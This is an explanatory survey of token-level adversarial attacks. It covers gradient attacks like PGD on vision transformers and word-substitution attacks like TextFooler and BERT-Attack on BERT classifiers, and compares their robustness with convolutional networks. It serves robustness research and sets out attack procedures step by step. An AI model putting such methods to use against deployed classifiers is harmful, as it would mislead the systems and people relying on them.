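# Token-level adversarial attacks on transformers, and whether transformers are more sensitive to them than convolutional networks

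## Tokens, attention and how an attack is measured

A token-level adversarial attack changes a few pieces of a transformer's input to make the model give a wrong answer. Transformers are the neural networks behind most current language models, and since 2020 they have also been a common choice for recognising images. A transformer reads its input as a sequence of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words in a text and small squares of pixels in an image. An attacker can often turn a correct classification into an error by changing only one or two tokens. In 2021 and 2022, several research groups reported that convolutional networks, the older standard for images, withstood such attacks better than transformers did. Yet transformers had looked at least as robust as convolutional networks when the attacker changed every pixel slightly.

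### Adversarial examples and the loss

A classifier takes an input $x$, such as a photograph, and returns a probability for each class. Its answer is the class with the highest probability. A number called the *loss* measures how wrong that answer is. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct class. A probability of 0.9 means a loss of about 0.11, and a probability of 0.05 means a loss of about 3. Training adjusts the model's parameters, $\theta$, to lower the loss over many examples, whereas an attacker keeps $\theta$ fixed and changes $x$ to raise the loss.

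The term "adversarial example" comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), which reported that a carefully chosen change, too small for a person to see, could alter a network's prediction arbitrarily. The altered images often misled other networks too, including some with different training data. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, then gave a cheap way to produce such images. The gradient of the loss $J(\theta, x, y)$ with respect to the input shows, for each pixel value, whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss for the correct label $y$. Their method moves every value by the same small amount $\epsilon$ in the harmful direction:

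$$\tilde{x} = x + \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

They explain that this works because tiny changes add up. In a linear model with $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, changing each input by at most $\epsilon$ can shift the output by $\epsilon m n$, which grows with the number of inputs. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If those values run from 0 to 1 and each moves by 4/255, the output shifts by about 2,361$m$. Completely rewriting one square of 16 by 16 pixels, which holds 768 values, could shift it by at most 768$m$ if all the weights are the same size. In such a model, a faint change everywhere therefore shifts the output about three times as much as a total rewrite of one square. Real networks are not this simple, and the success of attacks on a single square needs further explanation.

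Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) calls an attack *white-box* if it assumes full knowledge of the system, and *black-box* if the attacker has little or no knowledge beyond being able to submit inputs and see outputs. NIST counts *adaptive* attacks, which take account of the particular defence in use, as white-box. Few real attackers have full access, but assuming it lets researchers test the worst case. White-box attacks can also be more practical for comparing image models. Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, set black-box attacks aside because they rarely succeed when the attacker controls only 0.5% of the image.

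A *targeted* attack succeeds only if the model gives the particular wrong label the attacker wants. An untargeted attack is easier because any wrong label counts as success.

### From pictures and sentences to tokens

Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) introduced the vision transformer (ViT) in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, making as few changes as possible to a transformer designed for text. The model cuts an image of $H$ by $W$ pixels into a fixed grid of squares with side $P$, which gives $N = HW/P^2$ *image patches*, and turns each patch into one token. An image of 224 by 224 pixels with $P = 16$ gives a 14 by 14 grid, so $N = 196$ and each token covers 256 pixels, or about 0.5% of the image. At the higher resolution of 384 by 384 pixels, the same patch size gives 576 tokens, each covering about 0.17% of the image.

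An image patch of 256 pixels is a list of 768 numbers, since each pixel has three colour values. The model multiplies this list by a learned matrix to obtain a vector, the *embedding* of the patch, and adds another learned vector that encodes the patch's position in the grid. It also places an extra token at the front of the sequence, the *class token*, which corresponds to no part of the image. After the last layer, a small classifier uses only the class token's vector to produce the answer, so altering an image patch affects the answer only if it changes that vector.

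Text transformers split their input into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the transformer for machine translation, used vocabularies of about 37,000 and 32,000 tokens, made up of words and fragments of words. A common word is usually one token, while a rarer one such as "unwatchable" might become "un", "watch" and "able". The model looks up a learned vector for each token and, as with images, adds information about its position. A token is often a much larger share of a text than of an image. In a film review of 20 tokens, each one is 5% of the input.

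### Self-attention and convolution

In every layer of a transformer, tokens exchange information through *self-attention*. The model multiplies each token's current vector by three learned matrices to obtain a query, a key and a value. The dot product of token $i$'s query with token $j$'s key gives a score for the pair. A function called softmax turns the scores for token $i$ into positive weights that sum to 1, and the output for token $i$ is the average of all the values under these weights:

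$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{l} \exp(q_i \cdot k_l / \sqrt{d})}, \qquad o_i = \sum_{j} A_{ij} v_j$$

For all tokens at once, attention computes $\mathrm{softmax}(QK^\top/\sqrt{d})\,V$, where $d$ is the dimension of the query and key vectors. Vaswani and colleagues divided by $\sqrt{d}$ because they suspected that large dot products would otherwise push the softmax into a region where gradients almost vanish. The entry $A_{ij}$ of the softmax matrix is the *attention weight*, the share that token $j$'s content has in the updated representation of token $i$. A layer runs several such operations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own matrices. The "Base" version of ViT has 12 layers with 12 heads each.

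Because the softmax exponentiates the scores, modest differences between them can produce very unequal weights. For an image with 196 patches and a class token, each of the 197 tokens has a weight of about 0.005 if all scores are equal. If one token's score is higher than the rest by 5, its weight rises to 0.43. If it is higher by 8, its weight rises to 0.94, and that token supplies nearly everything the head passes on.

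A convolutional network slides small learned filters, often 3 by 3 pixels, across the image. The output at each position depends only on the pixels under the filter, so information from further away has to pass through several layers. Ten layers of 3 by 3 filters, moving one pixel at a time, reach ten pixels in each direction. In a transformer, any token can influence any other in one layer. This difference is greatest early in the network, because ResNet, the usual example of a convolutional network for images, shrinks the picture in stages and averages over all of it at the end, which eventually combines information from distant regions. Attention heads also vary in how much of the image they use. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that some heads in the lowest layers of ViT already draw on most of the image, while others draw only on nearby regions.

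A second difference, which may matter more for security, is that a trained convolutional filter applies the same weights to every image, while a transformer computes its attention weights from the input. An attacker who changes a token therefore changes both its content (the value) and, through the key, how much that content contributes to other tokens.

### Budgets for images

An attack is only informative if there is a limit on what the attacker may do, since anyone can change a classifier's answer by replacing a photograph of a panda with one of a bus. For images, the limit is usually a bound on some measure of the change $\delta = \tilde{x} - x$. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, set out the three common measures:

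- The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single value, $\max_i |\delta_i|$. The attacker may alter every pixel, but none by more than $\epsilon$.
- The $\ell_2$ norm is the ordinary Euclidean length, $\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$. It stays small when many values change by very little.
- The $\ell_0$ measure is the number of pixels that differ at all, with no regard to how much. Carlini and Wagner count a colour pixel once, even if all three of its colour values change.

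They also cautioned that none of these perfectly measures how similar two images look to a person. Fixed budgets still make results comparable. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public benchmark of robust models, uses an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 4/255 for ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. That is four steps on the 256-level brightness scale of an ordinary image file. *VanillaBench* (2026) still uses this budget for the 30 ImageNet models it takes from RobustBench.

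None of the three measures refers to tokens, so Joshi, Jagatap and Hegde (2021), in *Adversarial Token Attacks on Vision Transformers*, use a *block-sparse* budget. They divide the image into $B$ blocks and let the attacker change at most $K$ of them. When the blocks are a ViT's image patches, $K$ is the *token budget*. In the basic version, the attacker may change the chosen blocks by any amount. A "mixed-norm" version adds an $\ell_\infty$ bound on the change to each pixel. If each block is a single pixel, the budget reduces to $\ell_0$.

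The following table applies all four measures to three possible changes to a 224 by 224 image with values between 0 and 1.

| Change | $\ell_\infty$ | $\ell_2$ | $\ell_0$ (pixels) | Tokens changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every value moves by 4/255 | 0.016 | 6.1 | 50,176 | 196 |
| Every value in one image patch moves by 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.9 | 256 | 1 |
| Every value in 256 scattered pixels moves by 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.9 | 256 | up to 196 |

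The last two changes are the same size under the standard norms, although one rewrites a single token and the other may change all of them. Alignment with the grid also affects how many tokens change. An *adversarial patch* is any small area that an attacker has rewritten. Even if it is exactly 16 by 16 pixels, it overlaps four image patches when it sits across a corner of the grid. Gu and colleagues aligned their adversarial patches with the grid.

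### Why words need a different rule

Pixel values are close to continuous, so an attacker can follow the gradient in small steps. Text is made of discrete tokens, and a small step from one token's embedding generally lands on a vector that belongs to no token. *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (2021) identifies this discreteness and the difficulty of defining an acceptable change to a text as the two obstacles to using image methods on text.

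Limiting the number of tokens an attack can change does not ensure that the correct label stays the same. If "The plot is dull" becomes "The plot is gripping", only one word has changed, but a sentiment classifier that switches from "negative" to "positive" is correct both times. An attack on text therefore needs a rule about meaning as well as a limit on the number of words. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2018) aimed for replacements that keep both the meaning and the syntax of the original. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) later sorted the possible constraints into four categories: preserving the meaning, keeping the text grammatical, limiting how far the wording departs from the original, and avoiding anything that a human reader would find suspicious. Checking these constraints requires judgement, unlike computing a norm, so results for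 text are harder to compare.

### Robust accuracy and fooling rate

Croce and colleagues define *robust accuracy* as the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly under every change within the budget. Nobody can compute this exactly for a large network, because there are too many possible changes. Researchers instead run an attack and count the inputs that the model still classifies correctly, which gives an upper bound. If an attack fails on 60 of 100 images, robust accuracy is at most 60%, and a better attack might lower that bound to 40%. A certified defence proves a lower bound. When researchers compare two architectures, an attack that suits only one of them will make the other look more robust than it is.

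The *fooling rate* is the share of initially correct answers that the attack turns into errors. Inputs that the model gets wrong without any attack don't affect its fooling rate, but they lower its robust accuracy. The two measures can therefore rank the same models differently, as they did in one experiment by Joshi and colleagues, which left one image patch open to attack and set a tight limit on each pixel. The results were as follows.

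| Model | Accuracy without attack | Robust accuracy | Fooling rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT (224 by 224 input) | 88.70% | 68.77% | 22.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 85.38% | 67.44% | 21.0% |

The fooling rate here is one minus the ratio of robust accuracy to accuracy without attack. The ViT has higher robust accuracy only because it was more accurate before the attack, and the attack overturned a larger share of its correct answers. With about 300 test images, these gaps amount to only a few images, too few to show which model is weaker. Gu and colleagues use a stricter fooling rate that counts only images both models classify correctly before the attack, so that both are tested on the same images.

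### The comparison between architectures

The choice of budget can matter far more than the choice of measure. In *Patch-Fool*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) compared ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, a small ViT trained on ImageNet alone, under two budgets. The first attack used projected gradient descent, which takes repeated small gradient steps and moves the result back inside the budget whenever it leaves. When this attack could change every pixel by up to 0.001, the transformer's robust accuracy was 18.70 points higher than the ResNet's. When the attacker could instead change one image patch without limit, the transformer's robust accuracy was 16.31 points lower. Fu and colleagues then varied how many pixels the attacker changed within the patch, and by how much, and found that both strongly influenced which architecture was more robust.

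Comparing the sensitivity of transformers and convolutional networks makes little sense without specifying what the attacker may change. The models' training must also be comparable. Gu and colleagues found that technical choices such as the normalisation method also significantly affect robustness, and they retrained their ResNets with exactly the DeiT recipe before comparing the two. The remaining questions are under which attack budgets transformers are the weaker architecture, and whether self-attention is the reason.

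## Substituting words to fool text classifiers

A word substitution attack replaces a few words of a text with others meant to keep its meaning, until the classifier's answer changes. The usual reference point is TextFooler, which Jin, Jin and colleagues introduced in *Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019). They tested it on classifiers of sentiment, news topic and fake news, and on models for *entailment*, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. TextFooler is a black-box attack, but it needs the probability the classifier gives each class, so an attacker who sees only the final label cannot run it in this form.

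### TextFooler step by step

The attack begins by finding the words that matter most. Let $F_Y(X)$ be the probability the classifier gives the correct class $Y$ for the text $X$, and let $X_{\setminus w}$ be the same text without the word $w$. The importance of $w$ is the drop that its deletion causes:

$$I_w = F_Y(X) - F_Y(X_{\setminus w})$$

If deleting a word changes the predicted class, TextFooler adds the rise in the new class's probability to the word's score. It then sorts the words by importance and discards "stop words" such as "the" and "when", because replacing them tends to break the grammar.

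The attack starts with the most important word and collects up to 50 near-synonyms for it. These come from a set of word vectors built so that synonyms lie close together, and each must have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to the original word (identical directions score 1). The attack keeps only candidates with the same part of speech as the original. It then puts each candidate into the text and compares the result with the original text, using a separate neural network that turns sentences into vectors. It discards candidates that fall below a similarity threshold.

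If any remaining candidate changes the classifier's answer, TextFooler picks the one that keeps the text most similar to the original, and stops. Otherwise it keeps the candidate that lowers the correct class's probability the most and moves on to the next word.

Take the review "A charming film with a clever script", which a classifier rates positive with a probability of 0.94. All the scores in this example are invented. Deleting "charming" lowers the probability to 0.71, so its importance is 0.23. The importance of "clever" is 0.14, of "script" 0.02 and of "film" 0.01. The attack therefore tries "charming" first, and then "clever":

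| Word | Candidate | Outcome | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|---|---|
| charming | charm | rejected: a noun | not tested |
| charming | seductive | rejected: sentence too different | not tested |
| charming | delightful | no help | 0.95 |
| charming | cute | kept: lowest probability | 0.62 |
| clever | smart | no help | 0.66 |
| clever | ingenious | answer unchanged | 0.58 |
| clever | crafty | answer changes, similarity 0.85 | 0.41 |
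| clever | shrewd | answer changes, similarity 0.88 | 0.45 |

Both "crafty" and "shrewd" make the answer negative, and the attack chooses "shrewd" because it keeps the sentence closer to the original. The result, "A cute film with a shrewd script", differs in two of seven words. The attack queries the classifier 14 times: once for the original, seven times for the deletions and six times for the candidates.

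Much of TextFooler's effect comes from its ranking step, which chooses the words to change. Jin and colleagues tested this on BERT, a transformer that its developers first trained to predict hidden words in a large body of text. This *pretraining* gives the model general knowledge of the language, and a shorter round of training on labelled examples then turns it into a classifier. On MR, a set of one-sentence film reviews, TextFooler cut BERT's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5%. When the attack changed the same share of words but chose them at random, accuracy fell only to 68.3%.

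### Replacements that fit the context, and gradients

Substitutes chosen from a list of synonyms may not fit the sentence. In "The restaurant service was poor", for example, "poor" might become "broke". *BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) instead hides the word and generates substitutes with BERT, which was pretrained to predict hidden words, so "terrible" is a more likely suggestion. However, opposites often fit the same gap, and BERT may well predict "bad" in place of "good" in "the food was good". BAE therefore filters the 50 most likely words by part of speech and by sentence similarity, with a threshold of 0.8 for similarity. It can also insert new words next to important ones. The variant BAE-R only replaces words, while BAE-R+I replaces a word and then inserts another beside it.

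*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) uses BERT to suggest replacement words while leaving the original word in place. If "cat" were hidden in "I like the cat", BERT could suggest "dog", which is just as fluent but changes the meaning. Leaving "cat" visible keeps the suggestions closer to its meaning and lets a single run of BERT supply candidates for the whole text. When attacking sentiment classifiers, the method also uses a dictionary to remove antonyms. When BERT splits a word into several tokens, the attack tries combinations of replacement tokens and keeps those that form the most fluent text.

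BERT-Attack cut a BERT classifier's accuracy on Yelp reviews to 5.1% by changing 4.1% of the words, whereas TextFooler cut it to 6.6% by changing 12.8%. On long film reviews from IMDB, BERT-Attack needed 454 queries per text, compared with TextFooler's 1,134. The advantage disappeared on SNLI, an entailment dataset whose second sentences average eight words and so provide little context to use. Attacking those sentences, BERT-Attack reduced BERT's accuracy to 7.4% and TextFooler reduced it to 4.0%.

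A white-box attacker can save most of these queries. *HotFlip* (2017) introduced a way to estimate the effect of a swap from gradients, originally for classifiers that read single characters. *OutFlip* (2021) sets out the version for words. Each word enters the model as a list of zeros with a single 1 at its place in the vocabulary, so replacing word $a$ with word $b$ at position $i$ subtracts 1 at one place and adds 1 at another. The estimated change in the loss is the gradient's value for $b$ minus its value for $a$. If $e_a$ and $e_b$ are the embeddings of the two words and $g_i$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding at position $i$, this equals

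$$\Delta L \approx (e_b - e_a) \cdot g_i$$

The attacker considers only replacements that are similar enough to the original word and share its part of speech, and makes the swap with the largest estimate. One gradient computation gives the estimates for every possible swap in the text.

The estimate is a linear approximation, so it can be inaccurate over the large distances between word embeddings. Suppose embeddings had two dimensions, with "clever" at (1.0, 0.8), "crafty" at (0.9, 0.1) and "smart" at (1.1, 0.7), and the gradient at that position were (0.2, −1). The estimated rise in the loss is 0.68 for "crafty" and 0.12 for "smart". Under the invented probabilities in the table above, the loss would actually rise by 0.41 for "crafty" and fall by 0.06 for "smart". The estimates put the two words in the right order, but their values are wrong, so the attacker still has to run the model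 on the best few candidates.

### BERT compared with word-level convolutional networks

Jin and colleagues attacked three kinds of classifier. WordCNN is a convolutional network whose filters slide over three, four or five words at a time. WordLSTM is a recurrent network, which reads the words in order and updates an internal state at each one. The BERT model is the 12-layer version with 110 million parameters. The next table shows accuracy before and after the attack on 1,000 texts per dataset, with the share of words changed in brackets.

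| Dataset | Average words | WordCNN | WordLSTM | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR (film reviews, one sentence) | 20 | 78.0 → 2.8 (14.3%) | 80.7 → 3.1 (14.9%) | 86.0 → 11.5 (16.7%) |
| IMDB (film reviews, long) | 215 | 89.2 → 0.0 (3.5%) | 89.8 → 0.3 (5.1%) | 90.9 → 13.6 (6.1%) |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 152 | 93.8 → 1.1 (8.3%) | 96.0 → 2.1 (10.6%) | 97.0 → 6.6 (13.9%) |
| AG's News (topic) | 43 | 91.5 → 1.5 (15.2%) | 91.3 → 3.8 (18.6%) | 94.2 → 12.5 (22.0%) |
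| Fake news | 885 | 96.7 → 15.9 (11.0%) | 94.0 → 16.4 (10.1%) | 97.8 → 19.3 (11.7%) |

BERT kept the highest accuracy under attack on all five datasets, and the attack had to change more of the words in its inputs. The attack also overturned a smaller share of BERT's correct answers than of WordCNN's (85% against 100% on IMDB, and 87% against 98% on AG's News), so BERT's higher starting accuracy does not explain the result. Fu and colleagues found the reverse for images when they let the attacker rewrite one patch. Even so, BERT was far from robust, because the attack overturned at least four in five of its correct answers on every dataset.

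BERT's advantage nearly disappears on entailment, where it was compared with two recurrent models, InferSent and ESIM, rather than a convolutional network. On SNLI, accuracy after the attack was 3.5% for InferSent, 5.1% for ESIM and 4.0% for BERT. On MultiNLI, a more varied entailment dataset, BERT's accuracy after the attack was one to three points higher than that of the other two.

Garg and Ramakrishnan compared the same types of classifier on seven datasets, including Subj (subjective or objective sentences), MPQA (positive or negative opinions) and TREC (question types). Each cell below gives the word-level CNN's accuracy, then BERT's.

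| Dataset | No attack | TextFooler | BAE-R | BAE-R+I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 82.0 / 96.0 | 42.0 / 30.0 | 16.0 / 36.0 | 2.0 / 14.0 |
| Yelp | 85.0 / 95.0 | 36.0 / 27.0 | 23.0 / 31.0 | 9.0 / 12.0 |
| IMDB | 81.0 / 85.0 | 31.0 / 32.0 | 23.0 / 46.0 | 14.0 / 16.0 |
| MR | 76.7 / 85.3 | 21.2 / 30.7 | 20.8 / 44.1 | 7.9 / 19.2 |
| MPQA | 89.1 / 90.7 | 48.8 / 36.2 | 44.4 / 43.9 | 27.8 / 24.3 |
| Subj | 91.3 / 97.0 | 58.9 / 69.5 | 51.0 / 77.2 | 31.1 / 58.5 |
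| TREC | 93.2 / 97.6 | 47.6 / 42.8 | 29.6 / 37.2 | 8.4 / 20.2 |

Garg and Ramakrishnan conclude that BERT is more robust, possibly because of its size and pretraining. The TextFooler results support this less clearly, since BERT ended with lower accuracy than the CNN on Amazon, Yelp, MPQA and TREC. BAE-R may also make BERT look more robust than it is. It was weaker than TextFooler against BERT on six of the seven datasets, but stronger against the CNN on all seven. Garg and Ramakrishnan suspect that words proposed by BERT do little to disturb a classifier built from BERT, because the two share most of their parameters.

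A fairer comparison uses the most damaging attack on each model, chosen from all the BAE variants and TextFooler. Under these attacks, BERT has the highest accuracy on every dataset except MPQA. Its margin is 27 points on Subj, but only two or three on IMDB and Yelp.

Other synonym attacks also fooled a CNN more often than BERT. *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier* (Yuan, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) allowed up to 30% of the words to change and drew replacements from WordNet, a dictionary of synonyms. On AG's News, a greedy attack succeeded 76.1% of the time against the CNN and 33.2% against BERT. The genetic algorithm from *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, which keeps a population of altered texts and repeatedly combines and mutates the most promising, raised those rates to 88.7% and 65.5%. On the MR reviews, the genetic attack succeeded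 96.6% of the time against the CNN and 92.8% against BERT.

### Attention or pretraining

BERT differs from WordCNN in more than its use of attention. It is far larger, it splits rare words into pieces, and its whole network was pretrained on large amounts of text, whereas only WordCNN's word vectors were. The image comparison by Fu and colleagues avoided this pretraining imbalance because DeiT was trained only on ImageNet.

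Hsieh, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *On the Robustness of Self-Attentive Models*, argue that attention itself helps. Suppose an attacker changes the vector of token $j$ by $\Delta$. For every other token $i$, only one attention score changes, the one between $i$ and $j$, and the size of the change depends on how well $\Delta$ lines up with the vector of token $i$. If the token vectors point in many different directions, most of the scores barely move. For random vectors of length 1 in $d$ dimensions, and a change no longer than $\delta$, they prove that

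$$\mathbb{E}\,|s'_{ij} - s_{ij}| \le \frac{\lVert W^Q \rVert \, \lVert W^K \rVert \, \delta}{\sqrt{d}}$$

where $W^Q$ and $W^K$ are the matrices that produce queries and keys. With $d = 768$ and the other quantities equal to 1, the expected change is at most 0.036. In a recurrent network, by contrast, a change to one word alters the state at every later word.

This argument covers typical cases, but an attacker looks for the worst one. The bound grows with $\delta$ and doesn't cover the value that the changed token passes on. An attacker limited to a list of synonyms also has much less freedom over $\Delta$ than one who can paint anything into an image patch, so the result could hold for text and fail for images. The argument also doesn't explain an advantage over convolutional networks. In WordCNN, a word's direct influence is local too, because the word falls under at most 12 filter positions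 (three, four and five for the three filter widths).

Hsieh and colleagues trained a smaller, three-layer BERT from scratch to separate the effects of attention from those of pretraining. As a second control, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Double Perturbation*, trained a three-layer transformer, a CNN and other models on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded.

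| Experiment | LSTM | CNN | Transformer, no pretraining | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hsieh and colleagues, Yelp, any one word | 79% | not tested | 53% | 52% |
| Hsieh and colleagues, Yelp, synonym list | 27% | not tested | 15% | 6% |
| Zhang and colleagues, SST-2, genetic attack | 60.0% | 62.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Zhang and colleagues, SST-2, BAE | 68.3% | 71.0% | 74.3% | 61.5% |

When the attacker could replace the most important word with any other, pretraining made no difference on Yelp, and both transformers did better than the LSTM. When the attacker could use only synonyms, pretraining cut the attack's success rate from 15% to 6%. On SST-2, the transformer without pretraining was the easiest model to fool, which contradicts the idea that attention alone protects a classifier. Its 11-point disadvantage relative to the CNN is uncertain, because the genetic attack covered only 100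 texts and the gap is less than twice the standard error. The CNN also started from pretrained word vectors. The 32-point gap between the two transformers is much too large to be due to chance, though BERT's greater depth may explain part of it.

Given this evidence, BERT's advantage over the word CNN more likely comes from pretraining and size than from attention. *Model Robustness with Text Classification* (2020) attributes it to attention because changing one word lowered accuracy by one point for DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, and by 2.7 points for a CNN. But these figures are not comparable, because the attack on the CNN was white-box and the attack on DistilBERT was black-box.

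Tokenisation may also matter. Yuan and colleagues tested whether altered texts that fooled one model would fool others, using 63 models. Whether a model read characters, word pieces or whole words affected the success of these transferred attacks more than its architecture did. Texts made to fool CNNs fooled the BERT family 16.9% of the time, while texts made to fool the BERT family fooled CNNs 34.8% of the time. Yuan and colleagues also observed that BERT's predictions depended on more of a text's words, while other models often relied on a few keywords. That would make it harder to change BERT's answer with a few substitutions.

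Sentiment classification may be a poor test of attention. In *Unveiling Vulnerability of Self-Attention*, Liong, Wu and colleagues (2024) switched off about 1% of the entries in selected attention matrices of BERT without changing the text. This changed 27.4% of correct answers on the sentiment dataset SST-2, but at least 98.9% on three datasets that required reasoning or reading comprehension. They suggest that keywords are often enough to judge sentiment. The difference could instead come from text length. Attention matrices grow with the square of the length, so 1% meant about nine entries per matrix on SST-2 and between 611 and 2,151 on the other datasets.

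### Whether the altered texts keep their meaning

In all these figures, a changed answer counts as an error, even if the substitution changed what the text says and the new answer is right. Jin and colleagues acknowledge such cases. Replacing "kid" with "girl" hardly matters in a film review, but "a girl is running" no longer follows from "a kid with red hat is running". Li and colleagues changed "Some rooms have balconies" to "Many rooms have balconies", and the model's answer for "All of the rooms have balconies" went from contradiction to neutral. Counting this as an error is just as doubtful, because in strict logic neutral is a defensible answer for both versions.

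Most attack papers report tests with human judges, usually on about 100 texts per dataset. The table gives the share of texts that people classified correctly.

| Attack and target | Task | Original texts | Altered texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler on BERT (Garg and Ramakrishnan) | Sentiment, three datasets | 90–96% | 79–83% |
| BAE-R on BERT (Garg and Ramakrishnan) | Sentiment, three datasets | 90–96% | 84–85% |
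| BERT-Attack on BERT (Li and colleagues) | Sentiment, IMDB | 91% | 85% |
| BERT-Attack on BERT (Li and colleagues) | Entailment, MultiNLI | 90% | 70% |
| One-word attack on BERT (Hsieh and colleagues) | Sentiment, Yelp | not given | 68.8% |
| One-word attack on LSTM (Hsieh and colleagues) | Sentiment, Yelp | not given | 52.1% |

The TextFooler paper reported better results for its own attack. People gave the altered text the same label as the original for 92% of film reviews and 85% of entailment examples, and grammar ratings fell only from 4.22 to 4.01 out of 5 on the reviews. Garg and Ramakrishnan asked a slightly different question, which included whether the sentence looked like real data. On one dataset the rating fell from 4.26 to 3.17 for TextFooler and to 3.91 for BAE-R. The 52.1% in the last row is the most damaging figure, because people would score about 50% by guessing between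 two answers, so many of the successful attacks on that LSTM were probably not errors by the model.

The 2020 re-evaluation that sorted the constraints on text attacks into four categories also found that substitutions often changed the meaning and that 38% introduced grammatical errors. Its human surveys showed that the usual similarity thresholds were much too low. Raising the thresholds to match human judgement and making the grammar check stricter cut the attacks' success rate by more than 70 percentage points.

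Defenders of the attacks can reply that people still label most of the altered texts correctly. On MultiNLI, BERT-Attack lowered human judges' accuracy by 20 points and BERT's by about 77. Even if every human mistake came from a change of meaning, such changes would not explain most of BERT's mistakes. Context-aware attacks also partly address the complaint about style. However, Li and colleagues concede that BERT's substitutes are sometimes antonyms or irrelevant words, and Yuan and colleagues left out both BAE and BERT-Attack because neither guarantees a synonym.

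The two sides are partly measuring different things. A classifier that labels a clumsy but clearly negative sentence as positive has made a mistake, which is enough to show a weakness in the model. The stricter thresholds matter for showing that an attacker could also get the text past a careful reader.

The dispute also affects the comparison between architectures, because the attacks changed the texts more for some models than for others. On AG's News, TextFooler's altered texts had an average similarity to the originals of 0.76 for WordCNN and 0.57 for BERT. If both attacks had been required to average 0.76, BERT's lead would probably have grown. With the one-word attack, however, people found the altered texts for BERT easier to classify than those for the LSTM, so holding meaning constant would probably have helped the LSTM.

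### Attacks in 2026

Word substitution still works against pretrained classifiers. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (Singh, Brownlee and Elawady, 2026) presents GAversary, a genetic algorithm for attacking sentiment classifiers. It keeps 60 altered versions of a text, favours those closest to changing the classifier's answer, and combines and mutates them for up to 20 generations. It replaces words with others that fit the four words on either side. Because it picks positions at random instead of working down a ranked list, it can find combinations that a greedy attack misses.

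In the best case, GAversary reduced a classifier's accuracy from 76.8% to 5.8%, a fooling rate of 92%, while BAE reduced it to 27.6%, a fooling rate of 64%. However, GAversary changed nearly twice as many words, and its texts were slightly less similar to the originals. It also places no limit on similarity or part of speech, so some of its extra successes may come from changes that BAE would have rejected.

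## Pixel-level attacks and the first comparisons of the two architectures

An attacker who works on images can follow the gradient directly, without a list of synonyms. The first comparisons of vision transformers with convolutional networks used gradient attacks, mostly ones that change every pixel slightly.

### Projected gradient descent

The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), usually credited to *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). Starting from the original image $x_0$, it repeats the update

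$$x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x_0,\epsilon}\left(x_t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x J(\theta, x_t, y)\right)\right)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and clipping keeps each value within $\epsilon$ of the original. A single step with $\alpha = \epsilon$ gives the one-step method of Goodfellow and colleagues.

The table follows three pixel values on the 256-level scale of an image file. The budget is 4 levels, the step size is 3, and the gradients are invented.

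| | Value 1 | Value 2 | Value 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 120 | 64 | 200 |
| Gradient at the original | 0.8 | −0.1 | 0.02 |
| After step 1 | 123 | 61 | 203 |
| New gradient | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| After step 2, before clipping | 126 | 64 | 206 |
| After clipping | 124 | 64 | 204 |

The attack uses only the sign of the gradient, so the third value moves as far as the first. The second value reverses after one step because its gradient changes sign, a correction that a one-step attack cannot make.

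Two other attacks appear often in the comparisons. The Carlini-Wagner attack looks for the smallest change that makes the model predict the class the attacker wants. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) writes this as minimising $\lVert x - x' \rVert_2^2 + c\,f(x')$, where $f$ is the amount by which the highest score among the other classes exceeds the score of the attacker's class, or zero if it doesn't. AutoAttack, from *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), combines two self-tuning versions of PGD with a search for the smallest successful change and a black-box attack, and counts an image as robust only if all four attacks fail.

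### Four comparisons from 2021

Four groups published comparisons of transformers and convolutional networks between March and June 2021. The maximum change they allowed to each pixel ranged from a quarter of a brightness level to about 16 levels, which explains much of their disagreement.

In *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification*, Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2021) ran eight steps of PGD on 1,000 ImageNet images, allowing a change of one level. They paired ViTs with ResNets pretrained on the same data. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent, with the ViT first. In the model names, "/16" means that image patches are 16 pixels on each side, and "x3" means that the ResNet is three times as wide as usual.

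| Training data before fine-tuning | ViT-B/16, ResNet-101x1 | ViT-B/32, ResNet-50x3 | ViT-L/16, ResNet-101x3 | ViT-L/32, ResNet-152x4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (1.3 million images) | 14.3 / 2.0 | 17.2 / 4.8 | 13.0 / 7.3 | 16.0 / 10.5 |
| ImageNet-21k (12.8 million) | 10.3 / 10.5 | 15.9 / 13.0 | 16.2 / 14.4 | 24.7 / 13.9 |
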